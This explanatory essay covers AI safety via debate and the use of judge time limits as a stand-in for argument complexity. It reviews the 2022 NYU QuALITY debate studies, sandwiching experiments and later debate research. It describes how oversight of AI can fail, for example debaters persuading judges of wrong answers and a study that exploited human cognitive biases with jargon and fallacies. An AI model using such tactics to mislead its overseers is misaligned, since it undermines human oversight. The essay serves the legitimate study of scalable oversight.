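# Judge time limits as a measure of the argument complexity an overseer can handle

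## What is being measured when a judge is given a time limit?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, decides which answer to believe. Researchers testing the method have often given the judge a time limit, such as ninety seconds or five minutes.

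A time limit on a judge is meant to measure how complicated an argument an overseer (anyone who evaluates an AI system's work) can handle before oversight stops working. Researchers can't test this cleanly with arguments at the limit of human understanding, because nobody knows the right answers. They can instead give a judge an argument of ordinary difficulty and little time, hoping that the judge will behave as an unhurried judge would with a harder argument.

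### Why people need help to check AI systems

Much AI training depends on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This goes wrong when people prefer answers that look right but are wrong.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can show the machine how to do some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. There are other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, that a person cannot demonstrate but can still judge. In a third group, a person cannot judge the result either, because the behaviour is too hard to understand without help or the answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to spot.

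Researchers call the problem of supervising AI at that level *scalable oversight*. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback even though human judges have limited skills and time. In their scenario, an AI research agent works for twelve hours in a sealed datacentre, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. Somebody then has to decide whether the paper is good. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), directly judging the full output of an autonomous agent would be very difficult even for an expert.

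In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) distinguish limited skill from limited time. A reader may fail to check an answer because the text is dense and technical, or because it is long and finding the answer would take too much time.

### How debate is meant to help

In a debate, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system learns in training to do whatever persuades the judge. Irving and his co-authors rest the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

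"AI safety via debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, and the judge leans toward it because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge never compares the beaches, flights and February weather of every possible destination. The debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and if both debaters play well, the result is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't assess a champion's opening move but can count the score after two champions finish the game.

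Debate makes the judge's job smaller, but the judge still has to understand the remark about the passport and see that it matters. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly criticises oversight schemes that split hard problems into parts, because they assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. On hard research questions, even experts are likely to disagree about some parts. In a talk on debate research, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) said that "we're stuck" if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

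### Strong judges and weak judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier. It adds to the reasoning power of a strong judge, who can follow an argument she could not have devised and drops a bias once someone reveals it to her. A weak judge accepts any statement that fits his beliefs and dismisses the evidence against it, so the winning strategy may be a malicious one that relies on wrong arguments he finds agreeable. If this picture is right, debate should work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell thought it unclear whether people are above it.

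They also warned that the threshold model "is only intuition" and named two ways it could fail. The region between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them.

Recent results give some support to that second worry. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Among the AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold. These two judges seemed equally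 able before the debate but moved in opposite directions, which counts somewhat against the idea that debate works for any judge above a certain level of ability.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows the bad side of the amplifier. They generated debates about detective puzzles and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit known weaknesses of human judgment, using devices such as jargon, padding and logical fallacies. Across 369 participants, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using these devices, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so everyday rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

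If the threshold depends on the question as well as the judge, it is useful to know which arguments a given judge can follow. Irving and Askell listed nine properties they wanted in a task for testing this, and two matter here. The debaters should know more than the judge, since otherwise the experimenter could skip the debate and ask the judge. A definitive argument should also be longer than the debate allows, because if one debater can write out a full proof, the judge can check it without hearing from the opponent. Bowman gives an example from debates about long stories, in which the debaters support their claims with quotations. If such a debate runs long enough, they end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can read it and ignore the debate.

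That condition limits words rather than minutes, but the two are related. Irving and Askell published a sample debate about quantum computing with a cap of 3,000 words, and asked judges to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on it. At full length, judges would have to read and think about 150 to 200 words a minute.

A short time limit can also create both conditions at once. A judge who has no time to read a long story knows less about it than debaters who have read it, and the definitive argument, which is the story itself, is too long to present in the time available.

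### Time and complexity

Discussions of "how much time a judge has" often conflate several quantities. The *time limit* is the longest time the experimenter allows for one judgment. The *time used* is how long the judge takes, which can be much less. When Parrish and colleagues allowed 90 seconds, the median judge answered about a minute after the timer started. Extending a limit may change nothing if judges were not using all the time they already had.

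The *time needed* is how long a competent judge with no time limit would take to reach a given accuracy. A judge may need two minutes to be 70% sure of a verdict and an hour to be 95% sure. For some arguments, a particular judge may never reach 95%, even with unlimited time.

*Argument complexity* covers the features that make an argument hard to check regardless of the time limit. An argument may have many steps, force the judge to keep many things in mind at once, or rest on concepts the judge has never met. The claim that a short limit imitates a complex argument is only interesting if complexity can be varied and measured independently of time. If complexity were defined as the time needed to check an argument, the claim would be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

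A restaurant bill shows why the distinction matters. Suppose Maria is checking the bill for her table of twelve. With five minutes, she goes through it line by line and nearly always catches a mistake. She would do worse if she had only twenty seconds to check the same bill. She would also do worse if she still had five minutes but the bill were more complicated, with some dishes split three ways, a voucher covering drinks ordered before seven, and a service charge on a subtotal she has to work out herself.

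Suppose her accuracy drops from 95% to 70% both when she has only twenty seconds and when the bill is complicated. The causes may differ. In twenty seconds she probably never reached the line with the mistake, whereas on the complicated bill she may have read that line and seen nothing wrong, because she had lost track of the voucher or misunderstood the service charge. Giving her back her five minutes would restore her accuracy on the hurried check, but it is much less clear that another ten minutes would do the same for the complicated bill.

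Debate researchers use some questions that are hard because people lack time to read and others that are hard because they lack expertise. In a talk, Bowman describes a set of questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. People get these questions wrong if they can only skim the story for a minute. The talk also introduces GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Scientists from other fields do poorly on these even after searching the web for half an hour or 45 minutes.

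### Why experimenters reach for the clock

The main reasons to study complexity by limiting time are practical. To make an argument harder, somebody who knows the subject has to write it and somebody else has to confirm the answer, whereas shortening a limit means changing one number. Time is also continuous, so Parrish and colleagues could try 60, 90 and 120 seconds in their pilot rounds, but nobody knows how to make an argument a third more complex.

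Debate is meant for questions where no other source of truth exists, but researchers need to know the correct answers to score the judges in an experiment. Irving and Askell recognised how hard it is to find tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard to verify. Limiting the judge's time also avoids this difficulty, because the question and its correct answer stay the same.

A time limit lets the same person serve as either the weak judge or the strong one. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) set out to test oversight by "sandwiching", which uses a task on which a model beats the ordinary participants but not the experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts' standard shows how well they did. Normally this takes two groups of people with different training. With a five-minute limit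 on stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, able readers became the weak group, and readers without a limit could supply the standard. The same limit does not weaken everyone equally, though, because on a reading task it is partly a test of reading speed. The researchers dropped one participant, apparently a gifted speed-reader, who scored 89% without help while the other four averaged 49%.

There is a more principled reason to treat time as a measure of a judge's strength. Irving and Askell suggest that the right answer to a hard question about what people want might be the one a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, had access to all the world's knowledge, and could think for as long as they liked. More time moves a judge towards that ideal, so less time should move the judge away from it. Some theoretical schemes rely heavily on this idea. HCH, for instance, is an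 imagined tree of copies of one person, each able to pass sub-questions to further copies, and is meant to achieve the effect of very long thought by combining many short periods of thinking. But the ideal removes bias and ignorance as well as haste, and a time limit controls only haste.

Time limits are therefore a useful measure only if accuracy under a short limit predicts accuracy on arguments that are harder in themselves. In Maria's case, how often she goes wrong on the plain bill in twenty seconds would have to predict how often she would go wrong on the complicated one with the whole evening to check it.

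## What happened when judges had 90 seconds or five minutes?

In 2022 a research group at New York University ran two debate experiments in which judges answered questions about a story they had too little time to read. Judges had 90 seconds for each judgment in one experiment and five minutes in the other. In both, judges who read the debaters' arguments were no more accurate than judges who did not.

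### Stories that take twenty minutes to read

Both experiments took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and magazine articles make up much of the rest. The question writers, many of them literature graduates or teachers, read a whole text and then wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. They earned a bonus for every question that people could answer after reading the text but not after skimming it.

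To find those questions, Pang and colleagues tested each one on two sets of readers. Five people saw the question and the options first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose. They were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another three to five people read the whole text with no time limit. They picked the accepted answer about 91% of the time, though their own votes had helped decide which answer was accepted. In a cleaner test on 367 questions, with three new readers each, the majority answer was right 93.5% of the time.

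Pang and colleagues labelled about half of the questions "hard" because most of the hurried readers got them wrong. A question could be hard in this sense merely because the relevant paragraph was difficult to find. But the new readers, who had no time limit, also did worse on these questions. Their majority answers were right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the rest. Unhurried readers thought that 26% of the hard questions required at least a third of the text, only slightly more than the 22% of the others. They also rated slightly more of the hard questions as ambiguous or unanswerable, which may account for part of the gap in accuracy.

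The hurried readers also got better with practice. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, with the limit fixed at 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues think the readers probably learned better ways to search. Some of the rise may come from the researchers dropping weak readers, but the question writers were also getting feedback on how to make their questions harder, which would tend to lower accuracy. Readers given the same 45 seconds were therefore much weaker at the start of the project than at the end.

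*A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) explains why the New York group wanted these stories. The group was working towards sandwiching experiments in which reading time would stand in for expertise, so anyone who had spent 20 minutes on the story would count as an expert. The group eventually wanted a method that gives reliable answers even if no participant spends those 20 minutes.

Language models in 2022 coped badly with long texts, so the group at first used skilled human writers who had read the stories in place of AI debaters. If debate failed even with these writers, weak AI debaters could not be the reason.

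### One argument each and ninety seconds

Parrish and colleagues began with a very short debate, with one argument for each answer and no replies. They cut each question down to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. A wrong answer qualified if at least three of the five hurried readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the unhurried readers had named it the best decoy. The researchers dropped questions with no qualifying wrong answer.

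They then hired 14 freelance writers from 112 applicants. A writer read the story and argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, backed by one to three quotes of at most 250 characters each. Nobody told the writers which answer was right. They earned $18 per story, plus a bonus for every judge who chose their answer. The bonus was ten cents for a right answer and fifty cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. In total they made about $21 an hour.

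One question is what showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot. The right answer is that he had no idea he would count as a celebrity at a bar called the Kudos Room. The argument for it is that he is awed to be sitting there and taken aback when a woman recognises him. The wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at the banquet where he received a gold watch. Its defender quotes a line in which Si would have preferred something more tangible, and argues that he cares little for status and wants only enough money to live on. Both arguments use real quotes and make Si sound humble. A judge who hasn't read the story has to work out which one answers the question.

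Parrish and colleagues capped the length of the arguments partly so that judges could read them in time. Bowman's figure of 20 minutes for 5,000 words implies a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Two full-length arguments, with the average number of quotes at full length, come to nearly 400 words. A judge reading at that speed would need the entire 90 seconds for them, leaving no time for the story.

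The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All had scored at least 90% on a short reading test without a tight time limit. A judge could study the question and the two options for as long as she liked before starting the timer. The whole story then appeared, and clicking on a quote took her to its place in the text. After 90 seconds everything vanished, and she had another 30 seconds to settle on an answer, though she could also answer early. She received 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if she was right, and learned immediately whether she was.

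Each judge worked in three conditions at different times: with only the story, with the story and both writers' quotes, and with the story, the quotes and the arguments. No judge saw the same question in more than one condition, and three judges answered each question in each condition. The table gives their accuracy, split by which readers had originally found the wrong answer tempting.

| What judges saw | Wrong answer tempted hurried and unhurried readers | Tempted hurried readers only | Tempted unhurried readers only | Median time used |
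|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% | 69 seconds |
| Story and quotes | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 54 seconds |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% | 57 seconds |

Quotes raised judges' accuracy by four to ten percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered it by two to five points, which Parrish and colleagues treat as no clear effect rather than as harm. The pattern was the same when they counted the questions that all three judges, or at least two, got right. Judges did best with quotes alone and worst with only the story.

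The *debate advantage* is judge accuracy with the debate minus the accuracy of the same kind of judge, under the same limit, without it. Here it depends on what the judges without the debate saw. Judges with the full debate did one to five points better than judges who had only the story, but the quotes account for all of that gain. The debaters had picked those quotes to support their own sides, so judges who saw the quotes without the arguments still got some of a debate's benefit. The experiment therefore tested whether written arguments help a judge who already has each side's best evidence, and under this limit they did not.

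The table also shows that judges who had only the story did best on questions whose wrong answers had fooled the hurried readers of QuALITY, and worst on questions whose wrong answers had tempted only unhurried readers. One would expect the opposite, since these judges were doing nearly the same task as the hurried readers, with twice the time and half as many options. Parrish and colleagues suggest that the extra time and fewer options made searching easier, but they admit that this does not explain why those questions were the easiest of all. The difference is modest, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to use results from one short time limit to predict which questions people will get wrong under another.

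Arguments did influence the verdicts. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were about 1.2 points more likely to choose its answer, and each extra quote added 4.2 points when judges also had the arguments. The arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so favoring longer ones could not help judges find the right answer. In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them as too misleading. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them, but those who reported reading the quotes were significantly more accurate than those who did not.

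### How much the clock mattered

While the writers were still working, Parrish and colleagues tested different time limits on a separate group of 55 judges. They started with 60 seconds. Several judges complained that they had too little time to read the arguments, so in the next round half the questions had a limit of 90 seconds. Accuracy rose very slightly. In the last round, the limit was 90 seconds for half the questions and 120 for the rest.

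The researchers concluded that going from 60 to 120 seconds made "virtually no difference". If anything, judges were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. The small gain from longer limits came mostly from judges who had only the story. The complaints would suggest the opposite, because if judges with arguments had been failing for lack of time to read them, they should have gained the most.

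This pilot is the only part of the two experiments in which the researchers varied the time limit to see its effect, but no round compared 60 seconds directly with 120. Between rounds, the judges gained practice and the writers got feedback on which arguments had worked, so a comparison across rounds mixes the effect of the limit with the effects of practice and feedback. The range of limits was also narrow. At 250 words a minute, a judge can read 5% of a typical story in 60 seconds and 10% in 120. She is skimming with either limit, and we can't infer from the pilot what would happen at ten minutes, when she could read half the story.

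In the main experiment, most judges finished in under 90 seconds. The median times in the table count from when the judge started the timer. Quotes cut the median by 15 seconds, presumably because judges no longer had to search for the relevant passages. Arguments then added only three seconds. Reading two full-length arguments at an ordinary speed would take about 40 seconds, so judges either skimmed them or read them instead of looking at the story.

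The pay gave judges little reason to take more time. A judge who guessed by tossing a coin would make 35 cents per question on average, and one who was right 65% of the time would make 41 cents. To catch judges who weren't trying, the researchers made about one in ten questions easy and barred anyone who got too many of these wrong. The median judge got 88.9% of them right, so most were making an effort, but they didn't think another half minute was worth it.

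Parrish and colleagues also checked whether judges who spent longer on average were more accurate. They found no correlation in any condition, except for a very slight, statistically insignificant positive trend when judges saw arguments. This is weaker evidence against the value of time than it looks, because it compares different people. A slow reader may take 80 seconds to learn what a fast one learns in 40, and the comparison doesn't show how either would have done with the other's time.

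Differences between judges were large and fairly stable. Judges who did well with only the story tended to do well with the full debate too (correlation 0.43). In every condition, accuracy also rose by about four points between a judge's first ten questions and her last ten. By comparison, doubling the time limit had a barely detectable effect.

### Rebuttals and five minutes

In the comments under Bowman's post, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI safety via debate, wrote that he strongly suspected debates with several turns could handle these questions. If they couldn't, he would consider that "a pretty significant update" about debate or about human reasoning. The group added a second turn in its next experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) kept the earlier stories, questions and arguments,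 and hired new writers to rebut each argument.

One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has carried off a group of people. The choices are to deliver them unharmed to its masters, which is right, or to bounty hunters, which is wrong. In its rebuttal, the side defending the right answer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quotes a line in which the ship promises that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The other side's rebuttal calls the opposing argument deceptive for hiding the masters' ill intent, and adds that they are "likely bounty hunters from context clues". The honest side has an easily checked fact in its favour, which is how a rebuttal is supposed to help.

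The researchers were more selective about judges this time. From 144 applicants they hired 32 freelancers, preferring people with experience as teachers, writers or lawyers, and put them through a pilot. Each judge gave one opinion after the opening arguments or quotes and another after the rebuttals or further quotes, both with no time limit, and then a final opinion after up to five minutes with the story. The 16 judges with the best final answers went on to the main experiment.

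The researchers also used the pilot to set the time limit. Those 16 judges took a median of 73 seconds for the first opinion, 56 seconds for the second and 117 seconds for the last. To allow enough time even for slow or difficult cases, the researchers used the 75th percentile, which was 101 seconds for the first opinion and 195 seconds for the one with the story. These add up to 296 seconds, so they set the limit at five minutes per judgment.

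Parrish and colleagues chose the 90-second limit to stop judges from reading the story. They based the five-minute limit on how long good judges took when they had more freedom, so that it would seldom cut anyone off. Judges judged each question twice, before and after the rebuttals, so they could spend up to ten minutes on it, half the time an ordinary reader would need for the entire story.

Judges could now abstain by choosing the middle of a seven-point slider, which ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. Under a lenient pay scheme, judges did better to answer if they were at least 60% sure. A fully confident answer earned 60 cents if right and cost 60 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and some said in a survey that they disliked looking indecisive. The researchers then switched to a strict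 scheme, under which judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

In the table below, the last column leaves out abstentions and gives the share of actual answers that were right.

| Pay scheme and judgment | What judges saw | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, first | Story and quotes | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
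| Lenient, first | With arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Lenient, second | Story and quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Lenient, second | With arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Strict, first | Story and quotes | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Strict, first | With arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Strict, second | Story and quotes | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
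| Strict, second | With arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

When judges answered, arguments lowered their accuracy by about three points under the lenient scheme and made no difference under the strict scheme. After judges read the rebuttals, the share of correct verdicts fell from 72.8% to 72.2% under the lenient scheme. Under the strict scheme it rose by 4.1 points, but it also rose by 3.4 points among judges who saw no arguments, so most of the gain probably came from having a second look.

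Parrish and colleagues tested these differences with an analysis of variance, a test of whether groups differ by more than the ordinary scatter in the data would produce. They examined whether judges saw arguments, whether it was their first or second judgment, and which pay scheme applied. With abstentions left out, none of these factors had a significant effect on accuracy, alone or in combination. On the full seven-point scale, only the pay scheme had a significant effect. With 16 judges, this kind of test can easily miss a gap of three points. The result is compatible with a small harm or a small benefit, but it does not support the large benefit that supporters of debate had hoped for.

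Under the lenient scheme, judges who read the arguments were also confidently wrong more often and confidently right less often. Under the strict scheme, they were slightly less likely to be either. Confident mistakes are especially harmful for an overseer because nobody goes back to check them.

Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. Members of the team read four of the stories in full and rated every argument about them out of ten, based on whether they could think of a better one. Average ratings ranged from 7.1 for rebuttals on the wrong side to 7.9 for rebuttals on the right side. Between 85% and 90% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they were attacking.

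If the judges who abstained under the lenient scheme had guessed instead and been right half the time, judges with the story and quotes would have scored about 79% with a five-minute limit, compared with about 73% with 90 seconds in the single-turn study. But the five-minute experiment also had better judges and paid them differently, so we can't tell how much of the six-point gain came from the extra time.

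Bowman called the single-turn result a "very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. After the two-turn result, he wrote that the group was still hopeful about debate in general, but no longer expected it to work on these questions with such tight limits on time and discussion. In a later experiment on QuALITY stories, debate did help judges who could not read the story at all. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that they were 84% accurate with debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

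### Five minutes with a chat assistant

Judges short of time can gain a lot from some kinds of help. The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which had a five-minute limit, kept all four answer options and let people question an AI chat assistant that had access to the story. The four participants whose results counted were right 48.6% of the time without the assistant and 76.8% of the time with it. The assistant alone scored 59% to 67%, depending on how the researchers prompted it. One participant's most reliable strategy was to ask the assistant for a quote containing the answer and check it against the text. Quotes were also the only thing that had helped the judges in the single-turn study.

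People given five minutes scored 48.6%, which is strange because the readers who tested the original QuALITY questions scored 48.2% with only 45 seconds. Including the speed-reader whom Bowman and colleagues excluded raises the five-minute average to about 57%, still well short of the 91% that readers reach with no time limit.

The two groups were different people answering different samples of questions. The 45-second group got a bonus for each right answer and had practised on many questions, while the five-minute group had no direct reward for accuracy. So the comparison does not prove that the extra four minutes were no help, but it does make it risky to treat either time limit as a fixed level of ability, even when the task is the same.

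## Why did debate help those judges so little?

The simplest explanation is that the judges had no time to read the debates, but this explanation, like several others, fits the 90-second study much better than the five-minute one. If it is correct, the same arguments might have worked on people with more time, and we would learn little about debate itself from the two failures.

### Too little time to read

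The length caps in Parrish and colleagues' 90-second study limited the two arguments to a total of 1,000 characters and the quotes, at an average of 2.4 per argument, to another 1,200. That makes about 370 words, at roughly six characters a word including the space. Real debates could come close to this maximum, as in the example about the space pilot Si Pond, which has three quotes on each side and runs to about 365 words.

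Bowman and colleagues estimate that a 5,000-word story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, which implies a speed of 167 to 333 words a minute. At those speeds, reading 370 words takes between 67 and 133 seconds. At 250 words a minute, it takes 89 seconds, which leaves a judge no time to think.

Careful judges took about this long when nobody hurried them. In Parrish and colleagues' pilot for the five-minute study, good judges typically spent over a minute on the opening material and later spent another two minutes with the story. They could not have done most of that checking under a 90-second limit.

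So the limit was tight enough to matter, but most judges in the 90-second study never reached it. The median judge with the full debate answered after 57 seconds, enough time to read about 240 words. If she had needed more time to read, she would probably have used the remaining 33 seconds.

The five-minute study is a bigger problem for this explanation. Five minutes is enough to read 1,250 words, more than three times the length of the opening arguments and quotes, yet adding the arguments to the quotes still didn't help judges.

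An unchanged debate advantage under a longer limit may not rule out time pressure as the explanation, because judges without arguments got the extra time too. Extra time can raise accuracy with or without a debate. A judge who has only quotes can use it to look up the surrounding passages. This fits the earlier pilots, where longer limits helped mainly the judges who had only the story. But if extra time helps both groups, time pressure becomes a weaker explanation, because a tight limit more easily explains why everyone's accuracy was low than why arguments added nothing to quotes.

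When a commenter on his post asked where he would expect one-turn debate to work, Bowman said it would have to rely on "an extremely careful judge", which his group didn't quite have under the time limit. He thought it might work for fairly simple questions, where a debater can write out a complete argument and any flaw is easy to see. He expected debates with several turns to be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence their course.

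His point is more about checking arguments than reading them. When each side speaks only once, neither can point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge has to find them herself. The 89 seconds above don't include time for finding flaws.

### Arguments that nobody answers

In the 90-second study, the writers couldn't refute each other's lies because they worked independently and never saw the opposing argument. Parrish and colleagues thought this might be why some judges found the arguments more misleading than helpful.

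Paul Christiano's prediction that multi-turn debate could handle these questions rested on a similar idea. He allowed that such debates might have to become quite complicated, and that some other method might be easier. The failure of the five-minute study, which had a single round of rebuttals, is only weak evidence against his prediction. The researchers reused the opening arguments from the 90-second study, whose writers had no reason to expect a reply. The new writers knew that nobody would answer their rebuttals. The writer who inferred bounty hunters "from context clues" never had to say which clues. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) makes the same criticism of the two earlier studies. A debater who lies has to expect a challenge if the debate can always go on for another round.

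Some of the questions may also have been poorly suited to debate. When Parrish and colleagues reread a sample of the debates from the five-minute study, they found roughly two kinds of question. Some had one clearly right answer and one false answer, which put the writer defending the false answer at a serious disadvantage. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. The two sides were more evenly matched on these questions, and the wrong answer was often just less complete than the right one. A rebuttal can expose a false statement, but it can't do much to help a judge choose between two defensible readings.

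A commenter had raised this worry months earlier, asking whether a question with good arguments on both sides is a bad question. Bowman answered that one of the arguments was usually quite misleading, and that hurried readers couldn't reliably tell which. He added that people with no arguments and no time limit get about 90% of the questions right. That shows most of the questions have answers. But those people could read the whole story, so their success doesn't show that a short exchange of arguments could have settled the same questions.

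### Quotes, and a story to search

In the 90-second study, quotes accounted for the entire gain over the story alone. If a judge has already seen the best evidence for each side, an argument may add little.

A later and much more successful experiment supports this. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI systems debate QuALITY questions before judges who could not open the story. Software marked each quote as genuine or unverified. In a side experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the debaters submitted only quotes, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers concluded that free text of any kind makes the debater with the wrong answer more persuasive. They kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find debates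 with them more natural to read. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

The judges in 2022 could also ignore the debaters and search the story themselves. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that they learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. They were 63% to 70% accurate with only the story, so skimming did help. But the arguments also swayed them, since they voted more often for longer ones. It seems more likely that the arguments pulled judges towards right and wrong answers about equally.

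### Pay and distrust

The pay in the 90-second study may explain why judges stopped early. A judge who was right 65% of the time made 41 cents per question on average. If she took 60 seconds per question, she earned $24.60 an hour, not counting the time she spent on the question before starting the timer. To earn as much while taking the full 90 seconds, she would have needed about 61 cents per question, but a right answer paid only 55 cents. So as long as she had more questions to answer, even perfect accuracy would not have made up for the extra 30 seconds.

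Weak financial incentives can't explain the five-minute result so easily. Those judges lost money on every confident wrong answer, so they had reason to be careful, but arguments still didn't help them.

Distrust of the arguments may also have contributed, but it was probably not the main obstacle. Nearly a quarter of the judges in the survey had ignored the arguments, and the judges who used them did no better. Parrish and colleagues suggest that judges who have been fooled by a convincing explanation may start to doubt their own intuitions and rely only on the quotes. They also wonder whether it was a mistake to give people arguments that were misleading from the outset.

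Judges also have good reason to ignore an argument that nobody has checked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, single advisers quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, about 402 characters against 362. The researchers guess that advisers quoted more because judges had no reason to believe them without evidence, whereas a claim in a debate becomes more credible when an opponent fails to refute it. With only one argument per side, no claim could become more credible that way.

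### Evidence scattered through a story

Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with Christiano, replied to Bowman's post with what she had learned from debates about a short story. She did not expect debate to work robustly on questions like those, many of which were about implied meaning. Her debaters often didn't know why they read a passage as they did. Their impressions came partly from style and word choice, and they couldn't turn these into an argument. Barnes guessed that the New York group had a different problem, which was that its debates were too shallow.

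She also described a problem with evidence that is spread thinly over a text. Suppose ten passages each slightly support the right answer. An honest debater has to persuade the judge that all ten exist, that each one matters, and that they add to one another rather than repeat the same point. A debater limited to three quotes can't show this directly.

Still, the judges in 2022 saw a fair amount of text. Quotes of the maximum length from both sides would have added up to about 4% of a typical story. The debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* revealed 3.5% on average, and their judges were right 84% of the time. Those debaters could choose each new quote in response to what the opponent or the judge had just written, which may matter more than the amount of text.

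Khan and colleagues read every debate that their human judges got wrong. In 67% of them, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to show with quotes at all. The categories overlap, but on these questions scattered evidence seems to have been a smaller problem than poor choice of quotes.

### What later studies changed

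The best evidence that a short limit does not rule out a large benefit is the chat-assistant experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which found a gain of 28 points in five minutes. Participants' average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, so with help they were also much better at judging how likely they were to be right.

The limit did seem to change how people used the assistant. On the same study's untimed exam questions, participants exchanged about 11 messages per question with the assistant and restarted the conversation twice, often to ask about each answer option separately and see whether the replies were consistent. On the timed story questions, they exchanged about six messages and almost never restarted. The researchers think the time limit may be the reason. Skipping this consistency check probably did little harm with an assistant that wasn't trying to defend a wrong answer, but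 it could do more with a debater.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* dropped the time limit and hid the story from the judges. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The judge could ask questions between rounds and decided when to stop, and the average debate lasted 2.7 rounds. Bowman said in his 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that the students came in for several hours a week over several months and regularly discussed how to judge carefully. Even so, judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

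Judges received hourly pay whatever their results, but a leaderboard ranked them by the score

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who was 90% sure would gain on average from another round if she expected it to make her 92% sure. Judges often stopped anyway. In a third of the debates that they got wrong, they had ended the session after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could challenge their latest reasoning. In 38% they had missed a clear argument from the honest side. The researchers suspect that the effort of judging another round was a cost that their scoring had not taken into account. So stopping early is not peculiar to underpaid workers with a timer running.

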